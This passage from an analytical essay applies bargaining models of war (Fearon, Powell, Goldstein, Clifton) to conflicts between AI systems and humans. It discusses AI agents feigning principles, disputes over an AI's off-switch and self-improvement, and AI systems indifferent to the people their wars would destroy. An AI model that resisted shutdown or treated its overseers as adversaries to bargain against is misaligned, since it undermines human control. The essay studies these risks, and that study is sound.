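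It is harder to know that the program an agent shows will control its behaviour. A language model's behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers, which a rival cannot read like a short program. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which considers how the United States could reassure rivals about its use of powerful AI, notes that training sometimes fails to produce the intended behaviour and that verifying claims about AI systems is still an unsolved technical problem. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) suggests that language-model agents could make commitments based on their values instead of revealing source code, but it does not settle how to detect agents that only pretend to have principles.

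Two AI systems could also build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty, which Clifton calls a "value handshake". If both handed their weapons and the disputed prize to the successor before the draw, the loser would have nothing left to fight with. Clifton gives several reasons this might not happen in time. Designing a trustworthy successor could be slow, and an agent that stopped to do it might fall behind its rivals. AI systems might also become able to start destructive conflicts before they can design successors or inspect each other. Working out how willing a rival is to fight may take too much computation even for very advanced systems.

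Another option is to simulate the war and accept the result as binding. This could help parties who disagree about the odds. If A puts its own chance of winning at 70 percent and B puts A's chance at 40 percent, no lottery with a fixed q is acceptable to both, but both would prefer a faithful simulation to war. A expects 0.7 from the simulation and 0.6 from a real war, while B expects 0.6 and 0.5 respectively. A real war confined to 1 percent of the disputed territory might serve the same purpose at a small fraction of the cost.

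However, a faithful simulation needs accurate information about both sides' forces, which each side has reasons to hide. A small war may also favour a different side from a large one. Clifton proposes that a party could reveal its strength in return for a lottery whose odds reflect that strength and a promise that the other side will not exploit any military secrets it learns. That promise would have to be enforced, and so would the result, because the loser of a simulated war still has its real forces.

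Enforcement could instead come from outside the agents. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a sealed environment, called the Airlock, in which an agent can affect the world only through approved tools. Before each action, the agent must prove mathematically that the action complies with the contract, and a small program checks the proof. Ciliberto and colleagues proved that the contract's constraints hold even if the agent is hostile. The Airlock can also hold money and release it once the agent proves that the agreed work is done. In a dispute over money or computing time, a similar system could hold the prize and transfer it to the winner of a draw.

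Both parties would still have to trust the proof checker, the Airlock's software and the contract's description of what each tool does. The larger limitation for preventing war is that the Airlock controls only the actions that pass through it. It cannot restrain an army outside the system, even one that attacks the computers the Airlock runs on. The parties would have to put their forces under its control before the draw, as they would with a jointly built successor.

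Even with perfect enforcement, the parties would still have to agree on the odds of the draw. *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, by DiGiovanni, describes how AI agents that can make fully credible commitments and have no private information can still end up in conflict because they commit to incompatible demands. In the example with costs of 0.1, A might commit to refusing any q below 0.55 while B commits to refusing any q above 0.5. They would then fight even though both prefer every draw between 0.4 and 0.6 to war. Clifton suggests that agents could reduce this danger by making their demands conditional, so that a clash triggers another round of bargaining. But Clifton warns that being better able to make commitments could increase the losses from conflict, because it makes threats more credible as well as promises.

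## Does a narrower range make war more likely?

A narrower range makes war more likely when the obstacle to a deal stays the same size while the range shrinks. The obstacle may be uncertainty about the other side or an expected shift in power. If the obstacle shrinks in proportion to the range, the chance of war need not change. Without such an obstacle, two sides can settle within a range of 2 percent of the prize as easily as within one of 20 percent. Fearon likewise thought that military advantages that narrow the range usually contribute to war by making other causes worse.

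### A demand made without knowing the other side's cost

In Fearon's simplest model of private information, A demands a share of the prize, and B accepts or fights. Both know p, the probability that A would win a war, but only B knows its cost of fighting, c<sub>B</sub>. If A knew this cost, it would demand p + c<sub>B</sub>, the most that B would concede, and there would be no war.

Suppose A knows only that B's cost lies somewhere between 0 and C, with every value equally likely, and that both sides are risk-neutral. Write A's demand as p + m, where m is the margin A asks for above its odds of winning. B fights if its cost is below m, which has a probability of m/C. A then gets p − c<sub>A</sub> instead of p + m, so its expected payoff is

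p + m − (m/C)(m + c<sub>A</sub>).

A larger margin gives A more if B accepts, but makes B more likely to refuse. The two effects balance at m = (C − c<sub>A</sub>)/2, so

chance of war = m/C = (1 − c<sub>A</sub>/C)/2.

If A's cost is at least C, A asks for no more than p and B never fights. The table shows the formula's results at even odds.

| A's cost | Highest possible cost for B | Average width of the range | A's demand | Chance of war |
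|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 25% |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.505 | 25% |
| 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.595 | 47.5% |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0% |

In the second row the range is a tenth as wide as in the first, but the chance of war is the same, because A has less to lose if B refuses and also less to gain by asking for more. In the third row only A's cost has fallen. A can still gain a lot from a high demand and now loses little if B fights, so it takes nearly twice the risk. In the last row only B's cost has fallen. The range is narrower than in the first row, yet war never happens, because the extra share A might win is no longer worth the risk.

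The formula extends to the case where B's cost lies between L and L + D. The chance of war is then (1 − (c<sub>A</sub> + L)/D)/2, as long as this is not negative. The bargaining range is at least c<sub>A</sub> + L wide, and D is the size of A's uncertainty about B's cost. War becomes more likely as c<sub>A</sub> + L shrinks relative to D.

An AI that sees little cost in war raises the risk of war most clearly when it makes the demand. If humans make the demand and know that the AI's cost is low, they will ask for less. The risk can return if they don't know how low that cost is. For example, humans with a cost of 0.1 would run no risk of war against an AI whose cost lay between 0.1 and 0.3, but would accept a 25 percent chance of war if it lay between 0 and 0.2.

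### A's attitude to risk

If A is risk-seeking, it demands more, because a high demand is itself a gamble. In the next table, B is still risk-neutral and the costs are those in the first row above, but A has the utility function x<sup>r</sup>. War is worth 0.4 to A throughout. The last column gives the chance that B's cost is so low that no split would satisfy both sides.

| A's r | A's demand | Chance of war | Chance that no split exists |
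|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 0.505 | 2% | 0% |
| 1 | 0.55 | 25% | 0% |
| 1.2 | 0.58 | 42% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 0.62 | 61% | 21% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 83% | 66% |

When r is 1.2, there is always a split that both sides prefer to war, yet they fight 42 percent of the time. A slight preference for risk therefore causes many wars well before it closes the range. At r = 2, most wars happen because no such split exists. Even if B could prove its exact cost to A, they would still fight in 66 percent of cases, unless they could enforce a lottery.

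Powell pointed out that models of private information usually leave out wars of this second kind. In these models, the sides would settle if they knew everything about each other. In 1939, by contrast, Britain went to war as it grew more certain of what Hitler wanted, because it was unwilling to concede that much.

Caution on B's side has the opposite effect. If B has an exponent of 0.5 and A is risk-neutral, A can safely demand 75 percent of the prize, because B would concede that much even if it had no cost of fighting. Demanding more would risk a deal worth 0.35 more to A than war, and A does better not to. In this example, a risk-neutral AI facing cautious humans would get very favorable terms but would not cause a war.

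### Why B does not just tell A its cost

B could announce its cost of fighting before A makes its demand. Fearon proved that if B gives up nothing by making the announcement, and A does not choose its demand at random, A will make the same demand whatever B announces. If some announcement led A to demand less, B would make it whatever its actual cost, so A would learn nothing from it. In July 1914 Russian officials warned that they would not tolerate an Austrian attack on Serbia, but the German foreign secretary had already told his ambassador in London to expect "some blustering" from St. Petersburg.

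Proof would work better than talk, and Clifton notes that the possibility of proof can sometimes lead every party to reveal what it knows. In the model above, a B with no cost of fighting would want to prove it. A would then infer that any B that stayed silent had a higher cost, and would ask for more. The B with the next-lowest cost would therefore want to reveal it too, and so on. This fails if B cannot prove its cost, or if doing so would also reveal something it needs to hide, such as a secret weapon.

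A second chance to bargain might also prevent war. In Fearon's model, B can't make a counteroffer because it must fight if it rejects A's demand. Leventoğlu and Tarar, in *Does Private Information Lead to Delay or War in Crisis Bargaining?*, let the sides take turns making offers and go to war whenever they like. They found that if the dissatisfied side is patient enough, there is an equilibrium in which it answers a poor offer with a counteroffer and war never happens. They concluded that private information leads to war only when something also makes a side impatient, such as a leader's weak hold on power, slow communication, or a rival that is arming during the talks.

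A narrow range makes this route to peace harder, because B must be more patient. Suppose B holds 20 percent of the prize, has an even chance of winning a war, and could get 60 percent in the next round, when A would concede everything that the two sides save by avoiding war. If war would cost a determined B 5 percent of the prize's value in each period, B will wait if it values a payoff in the next round at 63 percent or more of the same payoff now. If both sides' costs fall to a tenth, B can get at most 51 percent of the prize in the next round, and it will wait only if it values a payoff then at 95 percent or more of the same payoff now. Exchanging offers quickly would help, because B would have less time to wait.

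### Uncertainty about strength

A may instead be unsure how strong B is. *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, by Slantchev and Tarar, gives a version in which B is either strong or weak. A can make an offer that satisfies both types, or a lower one that only a weak B would accept. It makes the lower offer if it puts the probability that B is strong below

k = g/(g + c<sub>A</sub> + c<sub>B</sub>),

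where g is the difference that B's type makes to the chance of winning.

Unlike in the earlier model, lowering both sides' costs of war makes war more likely. If g is 0.2, k is 50 percent when each side's cost is 0.1 and 91 percent when it is 0.01. If A thinks there is a 70 percent chance that B is strong, it makes the safe offer at the higher cost and the low offer at the lower cost. If its estimate is right, the low offer leads to war with a strong B 70 percent of the time.

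The corresponding threshold in Leventoğlu and Tarar's model, where A is unsure only of B's cost, does not change when all the costs fall in proportion. This is because the fall also narrows the range of costs B might have, whereas it does not narrow the range of strengths B might have. Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, reached a related conclusion without assuming any particular sequence of offers. They found that uncertainty about a rival's costs may be fairly harmless in negotiations, but that uncertainty about its strength makes peace much harder to guarantee.

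This matters for Goldstein's argument that humans and AI systems would be unusually likely to misjudge each other, because most of the reasons for it concern each side's strength. There would be no earlier wars of this kind to learn from. Scores on AI benchmarks do not translate into odds of victory, and people have little insight into how AI systems will pursue their goals. Weapons might also affect the two sides very differently, as biological weapons would.

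Difficulty alone could leave both sides equally unsure rather than in disagreement, so Goldstein adds that AI systems and humans may analyse the same evidence differently. Many people may also refuse to believe that an AI could be a serious opponent. They would in effect put their own chance of victory at 100 percent and see no reason to bargain.

In the version of the model that Goldstein uses, war destroys a fraction d of the prize. The bargaining range closes when each side is more optimistic about its own chances than its opponent is, and their estimates of A's chance of winning differ by more than d/(1 − d). If war destroys 20 percent of the prize, that threshold is 25 percentage points, but if war destroys only 2 percent, it is about 2 points, which ordinary errors of judgement could easily exceed.

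These figures assume risk-neutral parties, as does Goldstein's comparison of expected resources. Caution changes them substantially. If both sides are cautious (r = 0.5) and equally optimistic, a bargaining range exists until their estimates differ by 58 points in the more destructive war and 43 in the less destructive one.

Even a narrow range would remain if the two sides shared what they know, but they may have good reason not to. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's odds at fifty-fifty. Fearon attributes much of this difference to Japan's better intelligence and its knowledge of its own little-tested army. The Russians would not have believed Japan if it had simply said its army was good, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder.

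### Shifting power

The commitment problem between a rising side and a declining one can cause war even when both know everything about each other. Suppose the prize yields benefits in every period, and A's chance of winning a war rises from p<sub>1</sub> now to p<sub>2</sub> from the next period on. Once A is stronger, it will demand as much as B will accept without fighting, whatever it promised before. The most A can offer B now is the whole prize for one period.

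In Fearon's model, B prefers to attack at once if

δp<sub>2</sub> − p<sub>1</sub> > c<sub>B</sub>(1 − δ)²,

where δ is the value of a payoff in the next period relative to the same payoff now. Fearon stressed that B does not attack because it expects A to attack later. B attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept once A was stronger.

When war costs B less, a smaller expected rise in A's chance of winning is enough to make B attack. For example, let δ be 0.9 and A's chance of winning a war now be 40 percent. If war would cost B as much as losing the whole prize for five periods, B attacks when A's chance is about to rise above 50 percent. If war would cost B only half a period's worth of the prize, B attacks when A's chance is about to rise above 45 percent.

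The effect is modest in this version because A makes all the demands and will keep whatever is saved by avoiding war. B gains little from avoiding a later war, so even the prospect of heavy destruction does little to deter it from attacking. Powell considered a case more favorable to peace, in which B makes the offers and keeps the savings. War again destroys a fraction d of the prize. If both sides are very patient, B attacks when A's chance of winning is about to rise by more than d/(1 − d), the same threshold as for disagreement about the odds.

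For example, suppose a war would destroy a fifth of the prize and each side has an even chance of winning. Fighting now is then worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to B. If A's chance is about to rise to 70 percent, B will later have to give A 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 and can keep 0.44, so B waits. If A's chance is about to rise to 80 percent, B will be able to keep only 0.36, so it fights now.

Powell assumed risk-neutral parties in this calculation. The table extends it to two sides with the same power utility, who start at even odds and would split the prize the same way in every later period. Each entry is the largest rise in A's chance of winning that B will accept without attacking.

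| Fraction destroyed | Both r = 0.5 | Both r = 1 | Both r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | B never attacks | 25 points | 14 points |
| 0.10 | 43 points | 11 points | no split even without a shift |
| 0.02 | 38 points | 2 points | no split even without a shift |

For the risk-neutral pair, peace depends almost entirely on how much war would destroy. The cautious pair can remain at peace through a large shift even when war would destroy almost nothing, because the gamble itself deters them. Attitudes to risk therefore matter more for peace if war becomes less destructive, since little else maintains the bargaining range.

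A first-strike advantage has a similar effect, because a side that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to attack first. Let p<sub>f</sub> be A's chance of winning if it strikes first and p<sub>s</sub> its chance if B does. A split deters both risk-neutral sides from attacking only if it gives A more than p<sub>f</sub> − c<sub>A</sub> and less than p<sub>s</sub> + c<sub>B</sub>. Such a split exists only if the advantage, p<sub>f</sub> − p<sub>s</sub>, is smaller than the combined cost of war. That limit is 20 percentage points if war costs each side 0.1, and 2 points if it costs each side 0.01.

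Fearon separated this from another kind of offensive advantage, in which new weapons make total victory and total defeat more likely and stalemate less likely. Such weapons can make war less attractive to states that care most about survival, which widens the bargaining range. For risk-seeking sides, they would make war more attractive and narrow the range.

Peace also has running costs that the basic model ignores. Powell noted that a state may prefer war if deterring a rival forever costs more than trying to eliminate it. In 1953, President Eisenhower worried that the endless expense of deterring the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war. If each side must spend a share g of the prize on deterrence for as long as both survive, the range for risk-neutral parties shrinks from c<sub>A</sub> + c<sub>B</sub> to c<sub>A</sub> + c<sub>B</sub> − 2g. It disappears once the two sides'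 combined spending on deterrence equals their combined costs of war.

### How sudden would a shift toward AI be?

Goldstein gives three reasons to expect power to shift toward AI systems. Their performance improves predictably with more data and computing power, some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow, and AI systems may increasingly improve themselves. Goldstein considers sudden jumps the most dangerous, because rivals can often adjust to gradual change by renegotiating.

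The evidence for jumps in military power is indirect. Goldstein's example of sudden improvement comes from benchmark scores, and he argues in the same paper that such scores do not indicate the odds of victory. An AI could also improve abruptly at a task that matters little in war. Steady improvement could be dangerous too, if it moved the odds by more than d/(1 − d) before the sides could agree on new terms.

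Some of the disputes would be about power itself. Humans might want an AI to accept an off-switch, or want to forbid it from improving itself. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, since even a limited right to it would shift some power to the AI.

Powell's analysis offers more hope for small concessions. It builds on Fearon's earlier result for territory that makes its owner stronger. If each small transfer changes the odds of winning only slightly, the weaker side gives way step by step and the two never fight. When war destroys a fixed fraction d of the prize, even a sudden jump in the odds need not cause war if it is smaller than d/(1 − d). A limited right to self-improvement could therefore be part of a deal if it changed the odds only slightly and both sides could tell that it did. But the less destructive war became, the smaller each step would have to be, and a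 weak side that avoided war this way could still lose most of the prize.

A declining side might not attack even when the condition holds, because the rising side has a reason to prevent the attack. Fearon noted that a rising state can gain by giving up some of its new strength if that removes the motive for attacking it. Goldstein's proposal to cap improvements in AI capabilities would have the same effect. Fearon also doubted that fear of Russia's growth was enough by itself to make Germany fight in 1914. He thought this fear made German leaders more willing to risk a war they still hoped to avoid, and that the war came about partly through misjudgements of what others would do.

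### Incompatible demands and conflict-prone preferences

Whether they bargain over splits or lotteries, two sides can clash by committing to incompatible demands. Suppose each side is equally likely to win a war, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. Each can insist on 55 percent of the prize or remain flexible. If both are flexible, they split the prize equally. If only one insists, the other concedes 55 percent to it. If both insist, they go to war.

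A risk-neutral A gains 0.05 by insisting if B is flexible and loses 0.05 if B also insists, so it insists if it thinks B is less than 50 percent likely to do so. If A is cautious, with r = 0.5, it insists only if that probability is below 11 percent. With r = 1.1, A insists if the probability is no higher than 77 percent. With r = 1.2, it always insists, because it would rather fight than accept 45 percent. Two sides with r = 1.2 would be certain to fight, even though both prefer an even split to war.

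Clifton argues that conflict-prone preferences such as risk-seeking and spite shrink the bargaining range, which worsens the problems of private information, commitment and incompatible demands. The calculations above support this for risk-seeking in all three cases.

Spite narrows the range in a different way, because a spiteful side counts its rival's losses as a partial gain. Suppose A is risk-neutral and war costs each side 0.1. If A values each unit that B loses at half a unit of its own, its reservation share is 0.47 instead of 0.40. If it values B's losses as highly as its own gains, its reservation share is 0.50. If both sides value each other's losses that highly, there is no range, because every loss to one is an equal gain to the other.

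Clifton thinks extreme preferences are unlikely, such as those of an agent that wants only to harm its rival, or one that would rather punish the rival forever than settle for less than its preferred terms. Milder versions could still arise by accident. For instance, an AI that learned its goals from human choices might copy a bias that makes people more belligerent than they would want to be on reflection. Clifton suggests that developers look for and remove training environments that reward such preferences, and test specifically for behavior that leads to conflict.

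### Do wars over a narrow range waste less?

For risk-neutral parties, the width of the range equals the combined cost of war, so a narrow range means each war wastes little. More wars might then do no harm overall. In the first row of the table of demands, the chance of war is 25 percent and the expected waste is about 3.1 percent of the prize. When A's cost alone falls to 0.01, the chance of war nearly doubles, but the expected waste falls to 2.7 percent. When all the costs fall to a tenth of their original values, the expected waste also falls to a tenth.

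The argument fails when the range narrows because one side has become more willing to gamble. War is then as destructive as before but happens more often. If A's exponent rises from 1 to 1.2, with the same costs on each side's own utility scale, the expected waste roughly doubles, to about 6 percent. The argument also fails when the costs look small only because the prize has become more valuable, since war then causes the same casualties and ruins the same cities as before.

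Another difficulty is that a conflict that is costly by human standards may not be costly to the AI systems that fight it, as Clifton notes. Two AI systems could have a narrow bargaining range because neither values the people and cities their war would destroy. Goldstein similarly doubts whether humans and AI systems could keep a war limited.

Finally, a cautious side can lose heavily from a war that destroys nothing. With an exponent of 0.5, it values an even chance of winning the whole prize the same as a certain quarter of it. Replacing an even split with such a war therefore hurts this side as much, before the outcome is known, as giving up half its share. A risk-neutral opponent would lose nothing from the same change, so it would have no reason of its own to avoid war.

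## How willing to gamble are the human states the model was built for?

Most leaders probably dislike gambles that could lose them their state, but nobody has measured this dislike well. Researchers using the best-known measure infer a state's attitude to risk from its alliances, and can mistake good luck for caution. Even leaders who don't like risk may choose a desperate gamble when they would lose office anyway under a poor peace.

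### The compulsive gambler

Fearon compared a risk-seeking leader to a compulsive gambler because such a leader would accept a series of gambles whose expected result was the end of the state and the regime. He doubted that many leaders have had such preferences, though he thought Hitler might be an exception.

Suppose a state can keep what it has or fight a rival of the same size for everything both own, at even odds. Winning doubles its territory. If its leader gets utility x<sup>r</sup> from territory x, doubling multiplies utility by 2<sup>r</sup>, so a war that destroys nothing is worth fighting whenever r is above 1. The same is true of every later war against an equal rival, even though the state has about a 3 percent chance of surviving five such wars and a 0.1 percent chance of surviving ten. If each war destroys a tenth of the combined territory, the leader keeps fighting only if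 r is above about 1.18.

Even a mild taste for gambling is therefore ruinous if it applies to everything a state owns. The argument is weaker for smaller prizes, because a leader could be risk-seeking over a border province without ever staking the whole state on it. Being risk-seeking over the province is enough to eliminate the bargaining range in a dispute about it.

### Inferring attitudes from alliances

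The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita made the main attempt to measure states' attitudes to risk. His original theory, from around 1981, placed defeat, the status quo and victory at equal distances along a line. It classed a leader as risk-averse if the leader valued the status quo more than the average of victory and defeat. In *The War Trap Revisited* (1985), he made attitudes to risk part of the model and estimated them from states' alliances. He assumed that cautious states choose safe policies, so he treated alliances that left a state's rivals little to gain from challenging it as a sign of caution.

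Scholz, Calbert and Smith reconstructed the calculation from Bueno de Mesquita's publications in *Unravelling Bueno de Mesquita's Group Decision Model*. The calculation first adds up what every other state could expect to gain by challenging the state in question, ignoring attitudes to risk. A simulation then finds the alliances that would make this total smallest and largest. The state's score, R, runs from −1 if its real alliances are the safest possible to 1 if they are the most exposed. The last step converts R into an exponent, (1 − R/3)/(1 + R/3).

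The model applies this exponent to the gap between an outcome and the best one, so a low exponent means risk-seeking, the reverse of r in the earlier tables. The last column below gives the minimum chance of the best outcome at which a state would give up the status quo for a gamble between the best and worst outcomes.

| Alliances | R | Exponent | Chance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safest possible | −1 | 2 | 75% |
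| Halfway | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| Three quarters of the way to most exposed | 0.5 | 0.71 | 39% |
| Most exposed possible | 1 | 0.5 | 29% |

Bueno de Mesquita reproduced several of his earlier results with the revised model. He also reported that it explained a substantial part of why some threats escalate to violence while others end peacefully. This is some evidence that the model helps predict conflict, but the score may not measure a taste for gambling. O'Neill objected that a state may have safe alliances because the safe policy happened to be attractive for other reasons.

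The score's neutral point is also doubtful. A state halfway between its safest and most exposed alliances counts as risk-neutral, but there is no evidence that it would be indifferent between a gamble and receiving the gamble's average payoff for certain. Scholz and colleagues noted that the 3 in the conversion formula appears arbitrary. Replacing it with 2 would make the exponents run from 1/3 to 3. The score might rank states by caution, but it cannot show whether any is risk-seeking enough to refuse every split.

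The earlier method had a similar weakness. Suppose defeat has a utility of 0, the status quo 0.6 and victory 1, so the leader counts as risk-averse. O'Neill pointed out that an analyst could divide defeat into three outcomes: a bad defeat, an ordinary one and an indecisive one. If these have utilities of 0, 0.1 and 0.2, the middle of the five outcomes is an indecisive defeat, with a utility of 0.2, and the same leader counts as risk-seeking.

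### Regimes, crises and individual leaders

Weitsman and Shambaugh (2002), in *International Systems, Domestic Structures, and Risk*, later used Bueno de Mesquita's alliance-based indicator to compare types of government among countries involved in Europe from 1816 to 1992. Democracy was associated with risk aversion whatever the strategic situation, although its components had different effects. States in transition from autocracy to democracy took more risks than states with stable governments. But democracies might have safer alliances for reasons unrelated to their risk attitudes, such as having more potential allies.

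*Initiation of Militarized Disputes Among Great Power Rivals, 1816-1975* (Huth, Bennett and Gelpi, 1995) measures nine great powers' attitudes to risk without using alliances. It codes them using prospect theory, which holds that people take more risks to avoid losses than to make gains. Its central hypothesis is that uncertainty about the international system affects cautious and daring leaders differently. O'Neill criticized an earlier model by the same researchers for classing a state as risk-averse if it avoided choices with unclear probabilities. Someone can dislike unclear odds and still enjoy roulette, where the odds are known.

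The same ambiguity affects a study described in Chicago Policy Review's *When Does War Transpire?* (2017). It found fewer conflicts per year when the distribution of power made wars harder to predict, after adjusting for factors such as shared borders, alliances and regime type. The bargaining model predicts this pattern for cautious states, because their bargaining range is wider at even odds than at lopsided ones. But leaders who merely dislike unclear odds would produce the same pattern.

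Individuals differ widely in how they respond to risk. *Who takes risks?* (Kowert and Hermann, 1997) reports that prospect theory holds up well in experiments but fails to predict the behavior of a third or more of the subjects. Research reviewed by O'Neill links risk-taking to traits such as impulsiveness and sensation-seeking, and to age and position in a company. People behave fairly consistently within one kind of danger, such as physical or financial danger, but differently across kinds, so a leader's caution with money is a poor guide to how that leader will behave in a crisis.

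Historians' case studies have different problems. Some scholars classed Britain and France as risk-seeking because they intervened at Suez in 1956, when staying out was more predictable. O'Neill replied that a cautious leader will also choose an uncertain option if it is good enough. For example, an agent with the utility √w prefers a 60 percent chance of $100 to a sure $30. He also noticed that scholars mostly studied decisions that went wrong. They were more likely to study Kennedy's failed invasion at the Bay of Pigs than his successful blockade of Cuba.

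### Risk without a unit

O'Neill identified a problem that better data would not solve. The usual definition of risk aversion does not apply to goals that have no unit of measurement, such as honor or security. He accepted that Fearon's model avoids this problem by treating war as a fight over territory, which can be measured, but he asked what the model's conclusions about risk mean for disputes over goals that cannot.

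O'Neill proposed two definitions of risk aversion that don't require a unit for measuring outcomes. The simpler one compares two decision-makers who face matching outcomes, such as defeat, the status quo and victory. Suppose one would give up the status quo for a 60 percent chance of victory, with defeat otherwise, while the other would insist on 75 percent. The second is more risk-averse than the first, even if nobody can measure how far apart the outcomes are. This definition cannot show that either is risk-averse in absolute terms.

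His other definition can, if the goal has several parts. Suppose a state could gain a port and an alliance, and can choose between two coin flips. One gives it both or neither, and the other always gives it exactly one. Either way, it has a 50 percent chance of getting the port and a 50 percent chance of getting the alliance. A risk-averse state prefers to be sure of one, a risk-seeking state prefers both or neither, and a risk-neutral state is indifferent.

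O'Neill tested this definition on a published model of foreign policy in which a state's utility is a product of powers of two goods, its security and its progress toward other goals. Suppose the utility is the square root of one good times the square root of the other, and each good can be at a level of 1 or 4. The utility is then 4 if both goods are at the high level, 2 if only one is, and 1 if neither is. An even chance of both being high or both being low has an average utility of 2.5, so the state prefers that gamble to a guarantee of exactly one high good. The state is risk-seeking by this definition even though each extra unit of either good adds less utility than the last.

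The result shows a limit of the definition. Almost everyone would rather gamble on a pair of shoes than be sure of a single shoe, whatever their attitude to risk. O'Neill recognized this and advised choosing goods that do not obviously complement each other. That may be difficult in foreign policy, where a port may be worth far more with an ally to protect the route to it.

### Would computing power, energy or money give AI agents a unit?

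Computing power, energy and money are all measured in units that add up. An extra kilowatt-hour is the same amount of energy however much an agent already has, so a claim that an AI is risk-averse over energy has a clear meaning. That would remove part of the objection for AI agents that compete only for such resources. It would still apply to disputes over an off-switch or the right to self-improvement, which have no natural unit.

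An agent could still have different attitudes to risk for different resources. For example, O'Neill's investor could be risk-averse over money and risk-seeking over the vacation days the money buys.

Two AI agents that want chips might value a stock of them at its size to the power of 0.8, which makes each risk-averse over chips. If bulk discounts let them buy chips in proportion to their money to the power of 1.5, their utility from money has an exponent of 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, so they are risk-seeking over money. If a war over a budget has even odds and costs each side 0.05 in utility, it is worth 0.45 to each. Each would demand more than 51 percent of the money, so no split would satisfy both. But if they bought the chips together and divided them afterwards, each would accept anything above 37 percent of the chips. Whether a deal exists therefore depends on which resource they divide as well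 as on how each agent feels about risk in one unit.

### Leaders who gamble to keep their office

A leader can also gamble because of how political office works. Goemans and Fey (2008), in *Risky but Rational*, modeled leaders who care only about staying in power, which requires the support of more than half of a group of n people. A better outcome in the dispute makes each member of the group more likely to support the leader. In the simplest case, where this probability equals the country's share of the prize, x, the leader's chance of staying in office is approximately

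u(x) = Φ(√n × (x − ½)),

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable is below the number in brackets. The curve is S-shaped, so the leader is risk-seeking over poor outcomes and risk-averse over good ones.

With 200 supporters, a leader who expects a share of 40 percent has only an 8 percent chance of staying in office. Suppose a new military strategy offers a two-thirds chance of a 60 percent share and a one-third chance of total defeat. The country's average share is still 40 percent, but the leader's chance of staying in office rises to about 61 percent, because total defeat would leave the leader hardly worse off than a poor peace would. A leader who expects 60 percent already has a 92 percent chance of staying in office and has no reason to take such a gamble.

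Goemans and Fey offered this as a reply to Fearon, whose compulsive gambler likes risk over the whole range of outcomes. The leaders in their model like risk only when they are losing, which seems far more common. The underlying commitment problem is between leaders and their own supporters. The supporters would gain by promising not to punish a leader for a bad result, but no one can hold them to that promise.

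Whether the two sides settle depends on how much each leader's supporters demand. If one leader needs half the prize to have an even chance of staying in office and the other needs two thirds, no split gives both that chance. If the second needs only 40 percent, some splits do. Goemans and Fey proved that, with large groups of supporters, a leader who is winning will let the losing leader gamble on war in the first case but will offer enough to settle in the second. Their model assumes war has no costs, but they argued that the result also holds for costly wars because the gambling leader strictly prefers to fight.

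Their historical case is Germany's decision on January 9, 1917 to begin unrestricted submarine warfare, which its leaders knew would probably bring the United States into the war. They had become pessimistic about winning. Because they had refused political reforms at home, they needed conquests and reparations to reward the population for its sacrifices, and they feared that a peace without these gains would bring down the monarchy. Britain's leaders were confident of eventual victory and could reward their working class by extending the vote. They knew about the submarine threat but still demanded terms they expected Germany to reject.

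The case fits the model well, but Goemans and Fey presented it only to show that the mechanism can operate. The case also partly fits the account of a declining side that fights while it still can. According to an Austro-Hungarian diplomat's summary, the Germans reasoned that time favored the enemy and that the war would be hopeless after 1917.

### Caution and cost

Human states may also avoid war because of its costs, whatever their attitude to risk. Suppose a state's reservation share, the least it would accept rather than fight at even odds, is 45 percent of the prize. The state would have this reservation share if it were risk-neutral and expected the war to cost it 5 percent of the prize in lives and wealth. It would also have it if it expected no costs but was slightly cautious, with r = 0.87.

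A peaceful gamble would distinguish a cautious state from a risk-neutral one that avoids war only because of the deaths. If both were offered a choice between 47 percent of the prize and an even chance of winning all of it, the risk-neutral state would gamble, because the gamble is worth 50 percent on average and nobody dies in it. The cautious state would take the 47 percent. States rarely face such choices, so their record of avoiding wars doesn't show how much they were avoiding risk and how much they were avoiding deaths.

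Kim and Morrow argued in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* (1992) that no state starts a war it expects to be long and bloody, and that the largest wars began as small ones that other powers then joined. In their model, a rising state becomes more willing to fight as its taste for risk grows and as its expected costs of war fall.

The risk of losing office can affect either factor. If war endangers a leader's position whatever the result, that risk is one more cost of fighting. If only a bad result endangers it, the risk changes the curvature of the leader's utility function, as in Goemans and Fey's model.

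The difference matters when fighting becomes less destructive. If both states in the example found a way to fight without losing lives or wealth, the risk-neutral one would raise its demand from 45 to 50 percent of the prize, while the cautious one would still settle for 45.

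## Would an AI with linear or unbounded utility count war as cheap?

An AI with linear utility would consider the losses from war small relative to the prize if those losses stayed fixed while the prize grew. If war destroyed a constant fraction of the prize, the utility the AI lost would grow in proportion to the prize. Whether its utility is unbounded matters less, because an agent with unbounded utility can still be very cautious.

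### Linear, unbounded and risk-seeking

An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible has linear utility if it values each paperclip as much as the last, and unbounded utility if it never has enough of them. Linear utility makes it risk-neutral, not risk-seeking, so it would be indifferent between a guaranteed half of all possible paperclips and an even chance of getting all or none.

Utility can be unbounded without being linear. An agent with logarithmic utility gains the same amount from every doubling of its wealth. In an example from *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, going from $100,000 to $200,000 is worth as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. Such an agent has unbounded utility but is still risk-averse. It would be indifferent to a bet with even chances of doubling or halving its wealth, even though the bet would raise its wealth by 25 percent on average.

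Bounded utility doesn't guarantee caution either. In *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, Salamon considers AIs that value the number of copies of some genome, up to a limit of n copies. If n is small, the AI prefers a trillionth of the universe for certain to a 10 percent chance of the whole, because a trillionth is enough to make n copies. If n is as many copies as the universe can hold, the AI prefers the 10 percent chance, because its utility, though still bounded, is linear over everything it could win.

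An agent with bounded utility can even be risk-seeking. Suppose an AI needs 80 percent of a prize for some project and has no use for less. It would turn down 79 percent and fight for a 50 percent chance of the whole prize.

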